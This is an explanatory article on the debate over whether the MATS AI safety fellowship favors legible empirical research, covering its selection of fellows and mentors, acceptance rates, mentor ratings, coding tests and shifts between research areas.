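# The criticism that MATS and similar AI safety fellowships favor legible empirical research

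## What MATS does and what its critics say

MATS is a research fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Each fellow spends about three months in Berkeley or London on a research project, under a mentor who works in the field. Since late 2021, 631 people have taken part, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Similar fellowships include SPAR, PIBBSS, ERA and Pivotal, but MATS is the best known and attracts most of the criticism.

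Critics say, broadly, that MATS steers newcomers toward machine-learning experiments with quick, visible results, and toward jobs at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. They say this leaves too few people working on harder questions, such as what it would mean for a very capable AI system to have acceptable goals, and whether any current idea would give it such goals. Much of this criticism has appeared in comments on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, and MATS staff have often answered there.

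### From application to job

Applicants first choose one or more of seven tracks. The Empirical track covers experiments with machine-learning models. The Theory track covers mathematical and philosophical work on agency and on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The other five are strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and the founding of new organizations. In the first round, applicants provide their background, two references and two long written answers, and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Empirical applicants who pass this round then take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill. The coding assessment alone takes three to five hours. Applicants to the other tracks don't take these assessments.

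Next the applicant picks streams, each of which is led by one mentor or mentor team and has its own research topic. Mentors read the applications to their stream, often interview applicants or give them a work test, and rank the ones they want. A matching process then combines the mentors' and applicants' rankings.

How much say fellows have over their projects varies a good deal by stream, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. In the stream run by Anthropic researchers, mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks set the direction and let the fellow choose the tactics. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small group that works on theory, mentor and fellow choose a project together. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with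 a research manager, a MATS employee who tracks progress and helps when the work gets stuck. Fellows submit a research plan midway through the program and present their results at a symposium at the end.

Many fellows stay for an extension, which is a further 6 to 12 months of funded research. MATS reports that more than 80% of those who apply for the extension get it, and said in an earlier notice that about 75% of all fellows continue. The typical fellow therefore stays longer than three months, so the usual description of MATS as a three-month program better fits the first project. For the winter 2027 cohort, the stipend is $6,400 a month in the main program and $7,680 in the extension.

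Alumni have gone on to work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, the UK's AI Security Institute, and university groups. MATS counts 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 as working in AI safety or security, and says 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. The 75% figure does not separate safety jobs at frontier labs from those at nonprofits, which is the distinction some critics care about most.

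### A theory program that grew

MATS began as a program for theorists. In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, or SERI, ran a paid six-week trial, at ten hours a week, with one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. MATS stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". The organizers wanted more people working on alignment theory, by which they meant reasoning from first principles rather than running experiments. Each participant took an existing piece of research, usually a forum post, and wrote a clearer and longer version. Hubinger then decided who would go on to two months of original work. One early reader of the announcement asked the program to focus instead on the AI systems of the day.

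The program has since grown. The figures below come from MATS's cohort pages for *Summer 2022*, *Winter 2023*, *Winter 2024*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 |

The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows. MATS had more than four fellows per mentor in 2022 and just over one in 2026, though many of the newer mentors share a stream. Demand has also grown. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, compared with about 120 offers.

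In autumn 2026 MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three and added the tracks on biosecurity and on founding organizations. The first autumn cohort finished on December 4, and the next cohort begins on January 19, 2027. Applications for summer 2027 open on December 17. The total of 631 participants is up from 446 in the notice for summer 2026. The share of alumni in safety or security is 75%, down from about 80% in that notice, although MATS now leaves out everyone who finished in 2026.

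### Empirical, conceptual and legible work

Three words recur in the dispute, and projects that MATS lists for its winter 2023–24 cohort illustrate each of them.

Empirical research here means experiments on existing AI models. For example, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng studied language models that grade text, which tend to score their own output above text by others even when human readers see no difference in quality. They tested whether the models recognize their own writing and found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could do so to some degree without special training. When they trained models further, the bias toward a model's own text rose in line with its ability to recognize that text.

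Conceptual research is work on what the alignment problem is and which ideas could solve it, done mainly by argument or mathematics. Its most abstract branch is agent foundations, the study of what agents, goals and optimization are. Ali Cataltepe's project with Vanessa Kosoy is mathematical work of this kind. Some learning algorithms treat the environment as an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. These algorithms slow down as the number of states grows, even when the whole environment has a short description. Cataltepe and Kosoy built a mathematical language for assembling such automata from smaller pieces, and proved conditions under which the assembled automata run in a reasonable time. The work consists of definitions and proofs, with no experiments on language models.

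Legible work is work whose quality an outsider can judge quickly, such as a paper, a benchmark or a code release. A good example is InterpBench, a set of small neural networks trained to have known internal algorithms. Interpretability researchers try to find the algorithm inside a network, but they have trouble checking their methods because nobody knows the true algorithm. InterpBench lets anyone test whether a method finds the right one.

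Empirical research isn't always legible, since a researcher can spend months watching how a model behaves and have no results to show. Theoretical work can also be legible, because a mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing whether the theorem helps with alignment. In practice, though, experiments on popular models find an audience much faster. MATS lists 449 citations for the paper on self-recognition and 3 for the one on automata. That gap is poor evidence about which paper matters more, since far more people study language models, but a hiring manager or a grantmaker can look up citation counts.

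*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), written by MATS staff, describes three archetypes: the Iterator, who runs experiments within an existing research agenda; the Connector, who creates new agendas; and the Amplifier, who manages or supports other people's research.

### The dispute from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 the researcher Roman Leventov published *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, which asked for more teaching in the philosophy of science. Leventov argued that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at judging methods because the field has no settled framework, researchers understand the concept of risk poorly, and the subject overlaps with ethics. University students learn this skill from their supervisors over several years, but MATS fellows have only months, so Leventov wanted it taught directly. Leventov found almost nothing on the topic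 in the previous cohort's seminars beyond a debate about interpretability and a session on technical writing.

Leventov's letter also complained that too much alignment writing on LessWrong resembled philosophy more than science, and in the comments Leventov argued that five to seven conceptual approaches were probably enough for the whole field. This makes it hard to read the letter simply as an early call for more conceptual research. MATS staff replied that they already taught some of what the letter asked for. They had run workshops on research strategy the previous winter and planned others on originality. They also said that mentors have the final say over which projects to offer, and that MATS backs a varied set of agendas because different ones might prove useful in different futures.

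The debate turned to careers in 2024, when MATS published a post on talent needs. Critics objected that what employers want partly reflects where funding is available. The post also defined technical AI safety as research mainly about the current technological paradigm, with a preference for theory that has a strong basis in experiment. One reader objected that pure mathematics and careful philosophy are technical too.

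In November 2025, Ryan Kidd, one of the two directors of MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start and grow organizations. Kidd answered the worry that fast growth would lower standards by saying that programs such as MATS could keep their own standards high. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, disagreed and thought that the quality of the median participant had been falling for several cohorts. Kidd replied that fellows' technical ability had risen throughout, and suggested that Habryka was instead noticing a shift among mentors from theoretical to empirical agendas. Kidd also guessed that the average fellow now spends much more time on experiments, relative to reading about AI strategy, than fellows did three years earlier, and called this a good thing.

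So the two agree on a fair amount of what has changed. They disagree about whether anything important was lost.

### Four different charges

Critics of MATS often make several complaints at once, and a good answer to one can leave the others untouched.

Habryka also criticized what fellows understand and care about. In the exchange under Kidd's post, he claimed that by the end of a program half the participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. Kidd rejected this, citing personal experience. Habryka's criticism does not depend on the quality of fellows' projects, since a fellow may produce an excellent paper under close supervision and still choose problems badly later, without a mentor to pick them.

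The complaint that the research avoids the hard problems comes mainly from people other than Habryka. Tsvi, who writes on LessWrong as TsviBT, called the work that MATS encourages "streetlighty", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Tsvi argues that a newcomer would do better with a small grant and time to think from scratch, because the fellowship uses up energy and hope and places people among peers who pull them toward tractable topics. A commenter under Kidd's post wrote that MATS had removed nearly all of its mentors who worked on real problems in technical alignment and brought in many who work on easy, useless ones. Habryka comes close to this complaint in the same comments when doubting that applied safety work at the labs has made much difference, but that is a judgment on the labs' output. Habryka's criticisms of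 MATS itself concern fellows' understanding, their motivation and the pull of the labs. Habryka considers the program's biggest problem to be that almost nobody on the staff is a great researcher or even attempts the kind of work it tries to cultivate, which Habryka thinks makes MATS much harder for them to steer.

In the same discussion, a MATS mentor said that a large majority of the projects at a recent poster session looked shallow. The mentor partly blamed incentives, because legible projects do more for fellows' careers even when mentors want fellows to think slowly. The mentor had spent a three-month internship in 2017 thinking about AI safety, which led to some blog posts, and had picked fellows for the latest cohort who seemed happy to work that way. Tsvi made the related point that fellows are under pressure to apply for extensions and grants soon after they start, and a defender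 of MATS conceded that this pressure comes too early. These problems come from deadlines and the job market, so a fellow in agent foundations would feel them at least as much as one who runs experiments.

The final criticism is that MATS supplies workers to the frontier labs. Habryka argued that the organizations hiring machine-learning researchers have the most money and offer some of the best-paid and most prestigious jobs anywhere, so a program that follows demand will drift toward them. Habryka also considers these companies centrally responsible for the danger. Kidd disagrees that a safety job at such a company is wasted, and would like more people to do safety work at Anthropic. This disagreement is about where people work, which is a separate question from what they research. ARC's theorists and many people who build benchmarks work at nonprofits, and a lab could hire either.

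## How fellows are chosen

Kidd and Habryka's argument over the quality of fellows began when Kidd said that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Habryka, who thought the median fellow was getting worse, was amazed and replied that something must be badly wrong with how MATS evaluates people. Habryka allowed that later fellows might be better machine-learning researchers, but still thought they contributed less to the field than the early ones.

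Kidd replied that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, the first time it took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. He also said that mentors' ratings of fellows, their job placements and their scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, had "consistently increased". Habryka had claimed that half the fellows could not explain existential risk, but neither he nor Kidd had a count that could settle this.

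Kidd, who welcomed the shift toward experiments, added that MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but that fellows engaged with them less than with the seminars.

In 2023 MATS described its selection in terms much closer to Habryka's. Kidd (2023) wrote in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that the program designed its outreach and selection to attract people who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risk from AI. MATS required fellows to know as much about the field as someone who had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. One month into the in-person program, they also had to submit a plan naming the threat they were working against. When a reader questioned these barriers, a MATS organizer replied that a fellow who wasn't motivated to reduce this risk might go on to make AI more capable, and would take a place from someone who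 was.

By January 2026, MATS had softened its wording. *Applying to MATS* (2026) asked for strong motivation to pursue a career in AI safety research and dropped the earlier phrase about catastrophic risk. The ideal applicant still knew the material of an introductory course, but MATS encouraged people who fell short to apply. Its *Frequently asked questions* now says that applicants need no prior AI safety experience. MATS used to require basic knowledge of the field and now treats it as a preference, though the new wording doesn't prove that different people get in.

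### Why a falling acceptance rate proves little

Habryka argues that selection for MATS is adversarial, meaning that applicants adapt to the tests. MATS wants people who will reduce the danger from AI. Nobody can measure that in an applicant, so evaluators look at things that tend to go with it, such as coding scores, papers and references. As the program becomes a well-known route to highly paid jobs, it attracts people who mainly want those jobs, and applicants of every kind learn what the evaluators reward. They practice for the coding test and pick projects that will look good on the application. A high score then depends more on preparation and is weaker evidence of the quality MATS wants. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

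The acceptance rate is the number of places divided by the number of applications, so it falls when more people apply, whoever they are. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS grew roughly twentyfold in three years.

An invented example shows how quality could fall at the same time. Suppose that 90 people apply for 30 places, and half of them understand the alignment problem. The evaluators choose fellows by a coding test on which those people do no better than the rest, so about 15 of the 30 fellows understand the problem. A few years later, 2,000 people apply for 86 places, and 300 of them understand the problem. The evaluators use the same test, and about 13 of the 86 fellows understand it. The acceptance rate has dropped from 33% to 4.3% and the average coding score has risen, but fewer fellows understand the problem, even though far more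 applicants did.

The example assumes that evaluators ignore understanding. If they tested for it well, the 300 applicants who had it could fill the 86 places three times over. A big pool can therefore make good selection easier or harder, depending on what the evaluators measure. Habryka argued more narrowly that the theory of adversarial selection predicts a falling acceptance rate, so a falling rate can't count against the theory, whereas a rising rate would have. Kidd later said that the acceptance rates were never meant to settle the matter by themselves.

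Kidd also compared MATS with SPAR, a remote, part-time program that had just accepted about three times as many people, and offered to bet that SPAR participants have much less impact on average. Habryka agreed, and had never claimed that MATS would do as well if it accepted everyone.

Mentors' ratings are harder to dismiss because they describe fellows after months of work, but each rating measures how well a fellow did what that mentor wanted. A mentor who values careful thought about strategy might give a fast, incurious programmer 5 out of 10, while a mentor who wants experiments run quickly might give the same person 8. If MATS replaces the first mentor with the second, the average rating rises even though the fellow is no different. Habryka suspected that this had happened and asked whether MATS had ratings over time for each mentor, which would remove the problem.

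Kidd did not give such figures, but called Habryka's reading basically correct. More and more mentors care mainly about a fellow's ability to carry out research, usually in machine learning, and less about knowledge of strategy. Kidd saw this as "a feature, not a bug", and added that most of the technical mentors Habryka admires have the same priorities and think fellows can learn strategy and research taste on the job. Habryka agreed that people often can, but was pessimistic about recruiting anyone who did not already care deeply about existential risk.

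Critics who agree that fellows fall short would not all choose the same replacements. The mentor who found most of the posters at a recent session shallow was not convinced that concern about existential risk matters much in a technical researcher, and looked instead for a wish to understand very deeply how intelligence works. Habryka partly conceded the point, saying that concern about the risk matters for the people Lightcone would hire, but that a program like MATS built around an ambitious attempt to understand intelligence could also be exciting.

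### A fellow from two cohorts

Simon Lermen took part in MATS in summer 2023 (cohort 4.0) and summer 2025 (cohort 8.0), and compared the two on LessWrong. Lermen thought Habryka's claim about half the fellows was "sadly somewhat true". Some people in the 2025 cohort weren't particularly concerned about existential risk, or seemed never to have thought about it, but Lermen believed most of the cohort was very concerned. In an informal poll, a significant minority seemed to have preordered a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on that risk.

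Lermen's account supports a weaker charge than Habryka's. Lermen describes a noticeable group of indifferent fellows, but doesn't say they were half the cohort. Lermen also says that people who took the risk extremely seriously were already the exception in 2023. Habryka's complaint was about how well fellows explain the problem, and a worried fellow may still explain it badly.

The closest thing to a measurement of understanding is a self-rating by fellows in Lermen's first cohort. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that, on average, they rated their understanding of the major alignment agendas 1.75 points higher on a ten-point scale after the program, though two rated it a point lower. One participant commented that being in MATS had meant focusing on a few areas and spending less time on the overall picture, which might have reduced that understanding. These ratings can't replace a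 test, because people are poor judges of what they have failed to grasp.

Lermen proposed that applicants answer basic questions without the internet or a language model. They would explain why a system trained by trial and error might develop a drive for power, and why training might give an AI strange preferences that nobody predicted. They would say whether something smarter than humans is very dangerous and whether people will get only one chance to align it. Lermen also suggested asking applicants to describe from memory the views of a leading thinker in the field. Lermen thought that someone with high understanding and no technical skill was worth more to AI safety than someone with the reverse.

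One commenter disagreed strongly with that last claim. The commenter argued that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, and that the work now involves complicated training setups, so the field mostly needs people who can execute. In the commenter's view, someone can build excellent tools for alignment researchers without believing in existential risk at all, and the choice of fellows should be left almost entirely to mentors.

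Other readers replied that senior researchers have always had spare ideas, and that none of the current ideas looks likely to solve alignment. They added that a fellow who does good work at MATS may still do net harm by later helping OpenAI build more capable models. One reader thought that people who genuinely understood the arguments would be much less likely to take such a job. The first commenter then partly changed position, accepting that mentors think mainly about finishing the current project, so MATS might balance their choices by looking for people who will reduce the risk over a whole career.

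The commenter still thought Lermen's questions would be easy to game, and Habryka's argument about adversarial selection suggests the same. If MATS admitted people based on four known questions, applicants would memorize good answers, even if they had to take the test in a closed room without a language model. Unexpected follow-up questions in an interview would be harder to prepare for, but interviewing hundreds of people takes much longer than marking a test.

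### Average fellows and exceptional ones

Both sides have mostly argued about the typical fellow. Another commenter on Lermen's post pointed out that a few exceptional people may account for most of a cohort's effect on the field. MATS first chose people for their interest in a then-obscure subject, and later for their coding skill. The early fellows might have been slightly worse on average but more varied, with more people at the very top. The commenter described this as about 80% armchair reasoning. It fits Lermen's recollection that the 2023 cohort had a few extremely impressive people and also more very incompetent ones.

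A later cohort can be larger and better on average than an early one and still contain fewer exceptional people. Suppose that research ability follows a bell curve, and that a fellow counts as exceptional at 3 or above on some scale. An early cohort of 60 with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1.5 should contain about 1.4 exceptional people. A later cohort of 100 with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 should contain about 0.6. But if the early cohort's standard deviation was 1.2, it should contain about 0.4, fewer than the later one. So the argument depends heavily on how varied the early fellows were, and nobody has published figures on that.

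The share of fellows who are strong Connectors, the people who create new agendas, seems to have fallen, but Kidd thinks their number has generally risen as the program has grown. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd also expected growth to do more good overall, even if it lowered the average quality of researchers.

### Who published the 2026 analysis

*MATS fellow selection* (May 10, 2026), which appeared after the dispute, provides much better data. Its 31 analyses cover applications, mentors' ratings and alumni's publications, and it is the source of the count of 2,210 applications for summer 2026.

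The document names no author or publisher, and it is not on MATS's own website. It almost certainly came from someone working for or with MATS, because it uses anonymized application records and mentor evaluations that MATS would not normally give to outsiders, makes recommendations for the autumn 2026 cohort, and refers to a memo by Chris Ackerman, whom MATS lists as a research manager. There is no sign that MATS approved the conclusions, and some of the summaries disagree with the tables beneath them, so the counts are more trustworthy than the interpretation.

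### Ratings and coding scores

The ratings in *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, one of the 31 analyses, allow a partial check on Kidd's claim.

| Cohort | Average mentor rating, out of 10 | Fellows rated 8 or higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 (7.0) | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 (9.0) | 7.52 | 40% |

Ratings rose and then fell back over the three cohorts before the winter 2026 cohort, which had not started when Kidd wrote. They show neither the consistent increase Kidd described nor the decline Habryka saw, although Kidd may have had earlier cohorts in mind, and the rating forms changed over time.

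Each rating averages four scores: skill in the subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission. Two of these sound like what Habryka cares about, but *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single underlying factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation among fellows. A mentor who is impressed by a fellow's experiments also tends to give high marks for safety knowledge, so a high mark for knowledge may mostly reflect general approval.

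Coding scores help predict who is admitted, but they are a weak guide to how mentors later rate fellows. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* measures how well the scores predict admission using the AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with a tie counting as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The coding test had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78 for admission to the three cohorts from winter 2024–25 to winter 2026. Among those admitted, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' overall ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

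Fellows with higher coding scores tended to get somewhat lower marks for commitment to the mission in all three cohorts, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Selection alone could produce this pattern, though it appears to support Habryka. An applicant with a weak coding score usually gets in only by being strong in another way, such as obvious commitment. Coding skill and commitment will then be negatively correlated among the people admitted, even if they are unrelated among applicants. The data also can't show that coding skill is useless, because few people with very low scores became fellows.

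A follow-up of rejected applicants would help in evaluating selection, but *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found that none of the 17 programs it looked at had published one. The selection analysis, whose author is unnamed, advised MATS to drop the coding test or give it less weight. MATS still gives empirical applicants a coding assessment.

### How the empirical score works

For summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, whereas each stream had mostly reviewed its own before. According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied, excluding duplicates, and 1,991 passed a first screen by a language model. Language models then graded the applications against set criteria, and 804 people went on to apply to particular streams. The streams ranked 189 of these, and MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants.

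Applicants to the Empirical track got a combined score:

- Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams they are interested in, 0.85 if it is in a neighboring area, and 0.60 if it is distant.

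Suppose two applicants, Ana and Ben, are each scored out of 10. Ana has published experiments on language models. Ben is a mathematician with excellent papers on a subject far from AI safety.

| | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research skills × relevance | 7 × 1.0 = 7.0 | 9 × 0.60 = 5.4 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 8 | 3 |
| Software engineering | 8 | 5 |
| Mathematics | 6 | 9 |
| Technical execution | 7.6 | 4.8 |
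| Soft skills | 7 | 7 |
| Score | 7.21 | 5.43 |

Ana wins easily. Without the relevance multiplier, Ben would score 7.23 and narrowly beat her, even though he is a much weaker engineer. In this case, the discount for distant experience matters more than the weight on coding.

Theory was a separate track that Ben could have chosen, so the formula does not show that MATS turns theorists away. Streams ranked 75 of the 687 people who selected Theory, or 11%, and 147 of the 1,683 who selected Empirical, or 9%. Many people selected both, so some of those 75 may have gone to empirical streams. But the formula has no term for understanding why AI might be dangerous, so Ana and another applicant with the same marks could differ completely on that and still get the same score.

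MATS chose its composite weights by judgment. *Are the composite weights right?* estimated which weights would best predict the streams' choices among 480 empirical applicants who had reached the final stage. The estimated weights were 0.57 for research skills, 0.23 for mathematics (far above its current 0.07) and zero for machine-learning engineering. The zero counts against the idea that mentors simply pick the best machine-learning engineers. But these applicants had already passed a screen that rewarded such engineering, so mentors may have cared about it and found that most of the remaining applicants had enough.

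### The question about AI risks

The summer 2026 application form included questions meant to show whether people wanted to work on AI safety for the right reasons. One asked applicants to put AI risks in order, and their score from 0 to 100 measured how closely their order matched a reference order. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with the streams' choices. Streams ranked 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants and 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth. The AUC was 0.646, so a randomly chosen ranked applicant would score higher than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time.

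The author concludes that the question mainly separates applicants before mentors see the applications, because low scorers often drop out earlier. The evidence for this is thin, since the AUC was still 0.612 among empirical applicants who reached the streams, and the margins of error for the two figures overlap a good deal.

The form also asked about previous AI safety activities, such as courses and research programs. The number of kinds of activity an applicant selected predicted almost nothing, with an AUC of 0.525. A fault in the form scrambled some details about these activities but did not affect the count.

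These results suggest that mentors do not select against concern about AI risk, and may slightly favor it. The results don't show whether the chosen fellows understand the subject. An applicant can match the reference order by guessing what MATS wants to hear, and someone who has thought hard about the risks and disagrees with MATS will get a low score. The count of activities has a similar flaw, since a short course plus a brief research program scores higher than a year of serious work in one place. Habryka's complaint was that fellows could not explain the risk, and neither question requires applicants to explain anything.

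## Which mentors and projects the program offers

Mentors choose which applicants to take and usually propose or at least shape the projects, so MATS influences the research most when it decides who gets to mentor. MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which it chooses advisors, the advisors help choose mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose a specific project. In summer 2022, MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor. For winter 2026, Kidd gave the acceptance rate for mentor applicants as 27%.

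### How MATS picks mentors

Up to the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS's executives judged mentors themselves. They asked how much a research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it might open up a new approach if the field needed one. They also considered that MATS, with about 60 fellows in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, could unintentionally shift the whole field toward one style of research by backing too many mentors who shared it.

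Funders also influenced the choice. The size of a cohort depended on how much money MATS raised, which depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors. In MATS's interviews for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, funders of independent researchers said they wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. They were talking about grants to individuals, so this is only indirect evidence of how they judged mentors.

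MATS used advisors to help choose its mentors for winter 2024–25. The 87 people who applied to mentor asked for about 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to take 80. MATS listed about 100 possible advisors and invited 30, and 12 accepted. They came from safety nonprofits, frontier labs, policy think tanks and grantmakers. The advisors rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in areas they knew. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7, to widen the range of research and offset possible biases among the advisors.

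Most advisors listed several fields. Six worked on control (ways to limit the harm an untrustworthy AI system can do) or on attacking systems to find their flaws. Six worked on interpretability, and one on agent foundations. The typical applicant received four reviews, so a researcher in agent foundations could expect at least three to come from people in other fields.

If the specialist gives such a researcher 9 and the other three advisors give 5, 5 and 6, the average is 6.25, and the researcher gets in only if MATS wants the variety. If MATS counts the specialist's rating three times because the specialist is more confident, the average rises to about 7.2 and the researcher gets in anyway. MATS did take advisors' confidence into account and paid special attention to specialists when choosing mentors in neglected areas, so one person could have a lot of influence over who represented agent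 foundations.

The table gives the outcome by track. The acceptance rates follow from MATS's counts.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

MATS accepted 44% of applicants overall. Agency applicants did about as well as that, and interpretability applicants did much worse. This is some evidence that the advisors didn't shut out conceptual researchers. But the agency track covered cooperation between AI systems and the learning of human values as well as agent foundations, so agent foundations applicants may have done badly even though the track as a whole did not. Agency mentors also got slightly fewer fellows each than the average mentor.

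One reader of MATS's account objected that outsiders couldn't check the chain of trust from totals like these, and asked for the advisors' names. MATS replied that anonymity encouraged honest ratings, as in academic peer review. The reader answered that anonymous review is fairly recent in the history of science and doesn't have a great record. MATS later named ten of the advisors for that cohort, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ethan Perez of Anthropic, who have both mentored for MATS. MATS disregarded any ratings advisors gave their own applications.

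MATS staff still make important decisions after the advisors have given their ratings. *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), a job notice MATS posted in September, describes a manager who gathers ratings from a selection committee and from advisors, looks at how earlier fellows did, and proposes how many fellows each mentor and agenda should get. MATS's leaders then approve the plan. One of the questions in the notice is whether MATS should support more control research or more agent foundations.

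### From interpretability to control

In a comment under *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Kidd gave the shares of fellows' research for that winter and the plan for the following summer. The last column comes from MATS's figures for winter 2024–25.

| Area | Winter 2023–24 | Summer 2024 (planned) | Winter 2024–25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% | 23% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% | 17% | 22% |
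| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% | 31% |
| Everything else | 21% | 21% | 23% |

Interpretability's share fell by almost half in a year. During the winter 2023–24 program, one commenter had criticized MATS for sending into interpretability so many strong engineers who lacked the skills to judge whether it was useful. The commenter thought the field would be meaningfully worse off if MATS had kept doing this, and thought more highly of MATS after it changed course.

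That change does little to meet the complaint about conceptual research. The top three rows add up to 79%, 79% and 76%, so most of the places that interpretability lost went to two other areas that consist largely of experiments. (These are topics rather than methods, and some interpretability research, such as ARC's, is theoretical.)

The most recent breakdown, *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, is partial. It is part of the unsigned 2026 analysis of how MATS selects fellows, and it sorts 34 of the summer 2026 streams that were open to Empirical applicants. It counts 13 on control and oversight, 11 on dangerous capabilities, 8 on interpretability, 2 on security and 1 on something else, with one stream in two groups. It leaves out Nanda's stream, which has its own selection process, and any stream that took only theorists, so it doesn't show how much conceptual research MATS supported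 that summer.

The same analysis suggests the choice of mentors also affects who gets in. Mathematical skill was the best predictor of who got ranked among applicants to interpretability streams, but it predicted very little among applicants to control streams. If MATS replaces interpretability mentors with control mentors, it may therefore admit fewer mathematicians, even without changing its own scoring.

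A commenter under Lermen's post tried to count the mentors who study what agency is and how it works. The commenter found five "Agency" mentors in a recent cohort, but two of them worked on AI agents (software that carries out tasks) and one worked mostly on AI consciousness and welfare, which left two. An early cohort, probably winter 2022–23, had six, including John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Nate Soares, although it had far fewer mentors in total. This is one person's count, and it depends on a judgment about whose research goes deep enough. Still, a drop from six to two while the program was growing fast is hard to explain by definitions alone.

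MATS has since given theory its own track, which it introduces by saying that experiments alone may not solve the hardest problems in AI safety. This is close to the critics' own view. For autumn 2026 the track had eight streams. One was about when a learning process with limited computing power should come to trust another, and one was about developing a theory of intelligence that covers agents who model, threaten and merge with each other. The others included ARC's research on explaining neural networks, a stream on the moral status of AI systems, and one on how an AI system can prove that its outputs are correct. The commenter would probably count the first two but might not count the rest.

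MATS is also limited by who is willing to mentor. In 2024 Akash, a commenter who worked in AI policy, argued that fellows' interests depended largely on whom MATS selected, and that it should take on many more governance mentors. Kidd replied that MATS had approached seven governance researchers for summer 2023 and only one had been interested. A shortage of volunteers explains the small number of agency mentors less well, since 15 people applied to mentor in that track in winter 2024–25 and MATS took six.

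### Gillen's charge and Kidd's reply

Jeremy Gillen was the commenter who accused MATS of removing nearly all its mentors on real problems. Kidd answered that Gillen had two mentors in mind, and Gillen confirmed this, adding that he didn't know the details. Kidd said that both mentors do important research and had a lot of support from PIBBSS, another fellowship, and that one seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a junior researcher. He called removing them a tough decision, which MATS made with advice from its selection committee, including experts in the mentors' field, and feedback from past fellows. He had also offered to help both mentors hire people.

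The charge looks exaggerated because only two mentors were lost, but it depends heavily on what Gillen considers a real problem. If losing two people meant losing nearly everyone, then Gillen thought that hardly any of MATS's other technical mentors were working on a real problem. Someone who thinks control or interpretability could prevent a catastrophe would describe the same decision as a small change to a large program.

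Gillen later added a note that the comment had received too many upvotes for a low-effort criticism with no argument. In a further comment, he called MATS the most impressively well-run organization he had encountered and said that it supports good research overall. The remaining disagreement was about responsibility. Gillen thinks most of the alignment field has its priorities wrong, and that Kidd ought to do better than the field. In his view, a bad choice of research can be excused by a defense of it on its merits, but not by deference to a committee. He gave Kidd and his colleagues credit for offering such a defense.

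The committee's involvement weakens one part of the criticism. If experts in the two mentors' field advised on the decision, MATS probably didn't drop the mentors out of ignorance or dislike of theory. Kidd had also said in 2024 that he would have been excited to see several people, including Gillen, continue their agent foundations research at MIRI, which had by then turned toward governance.

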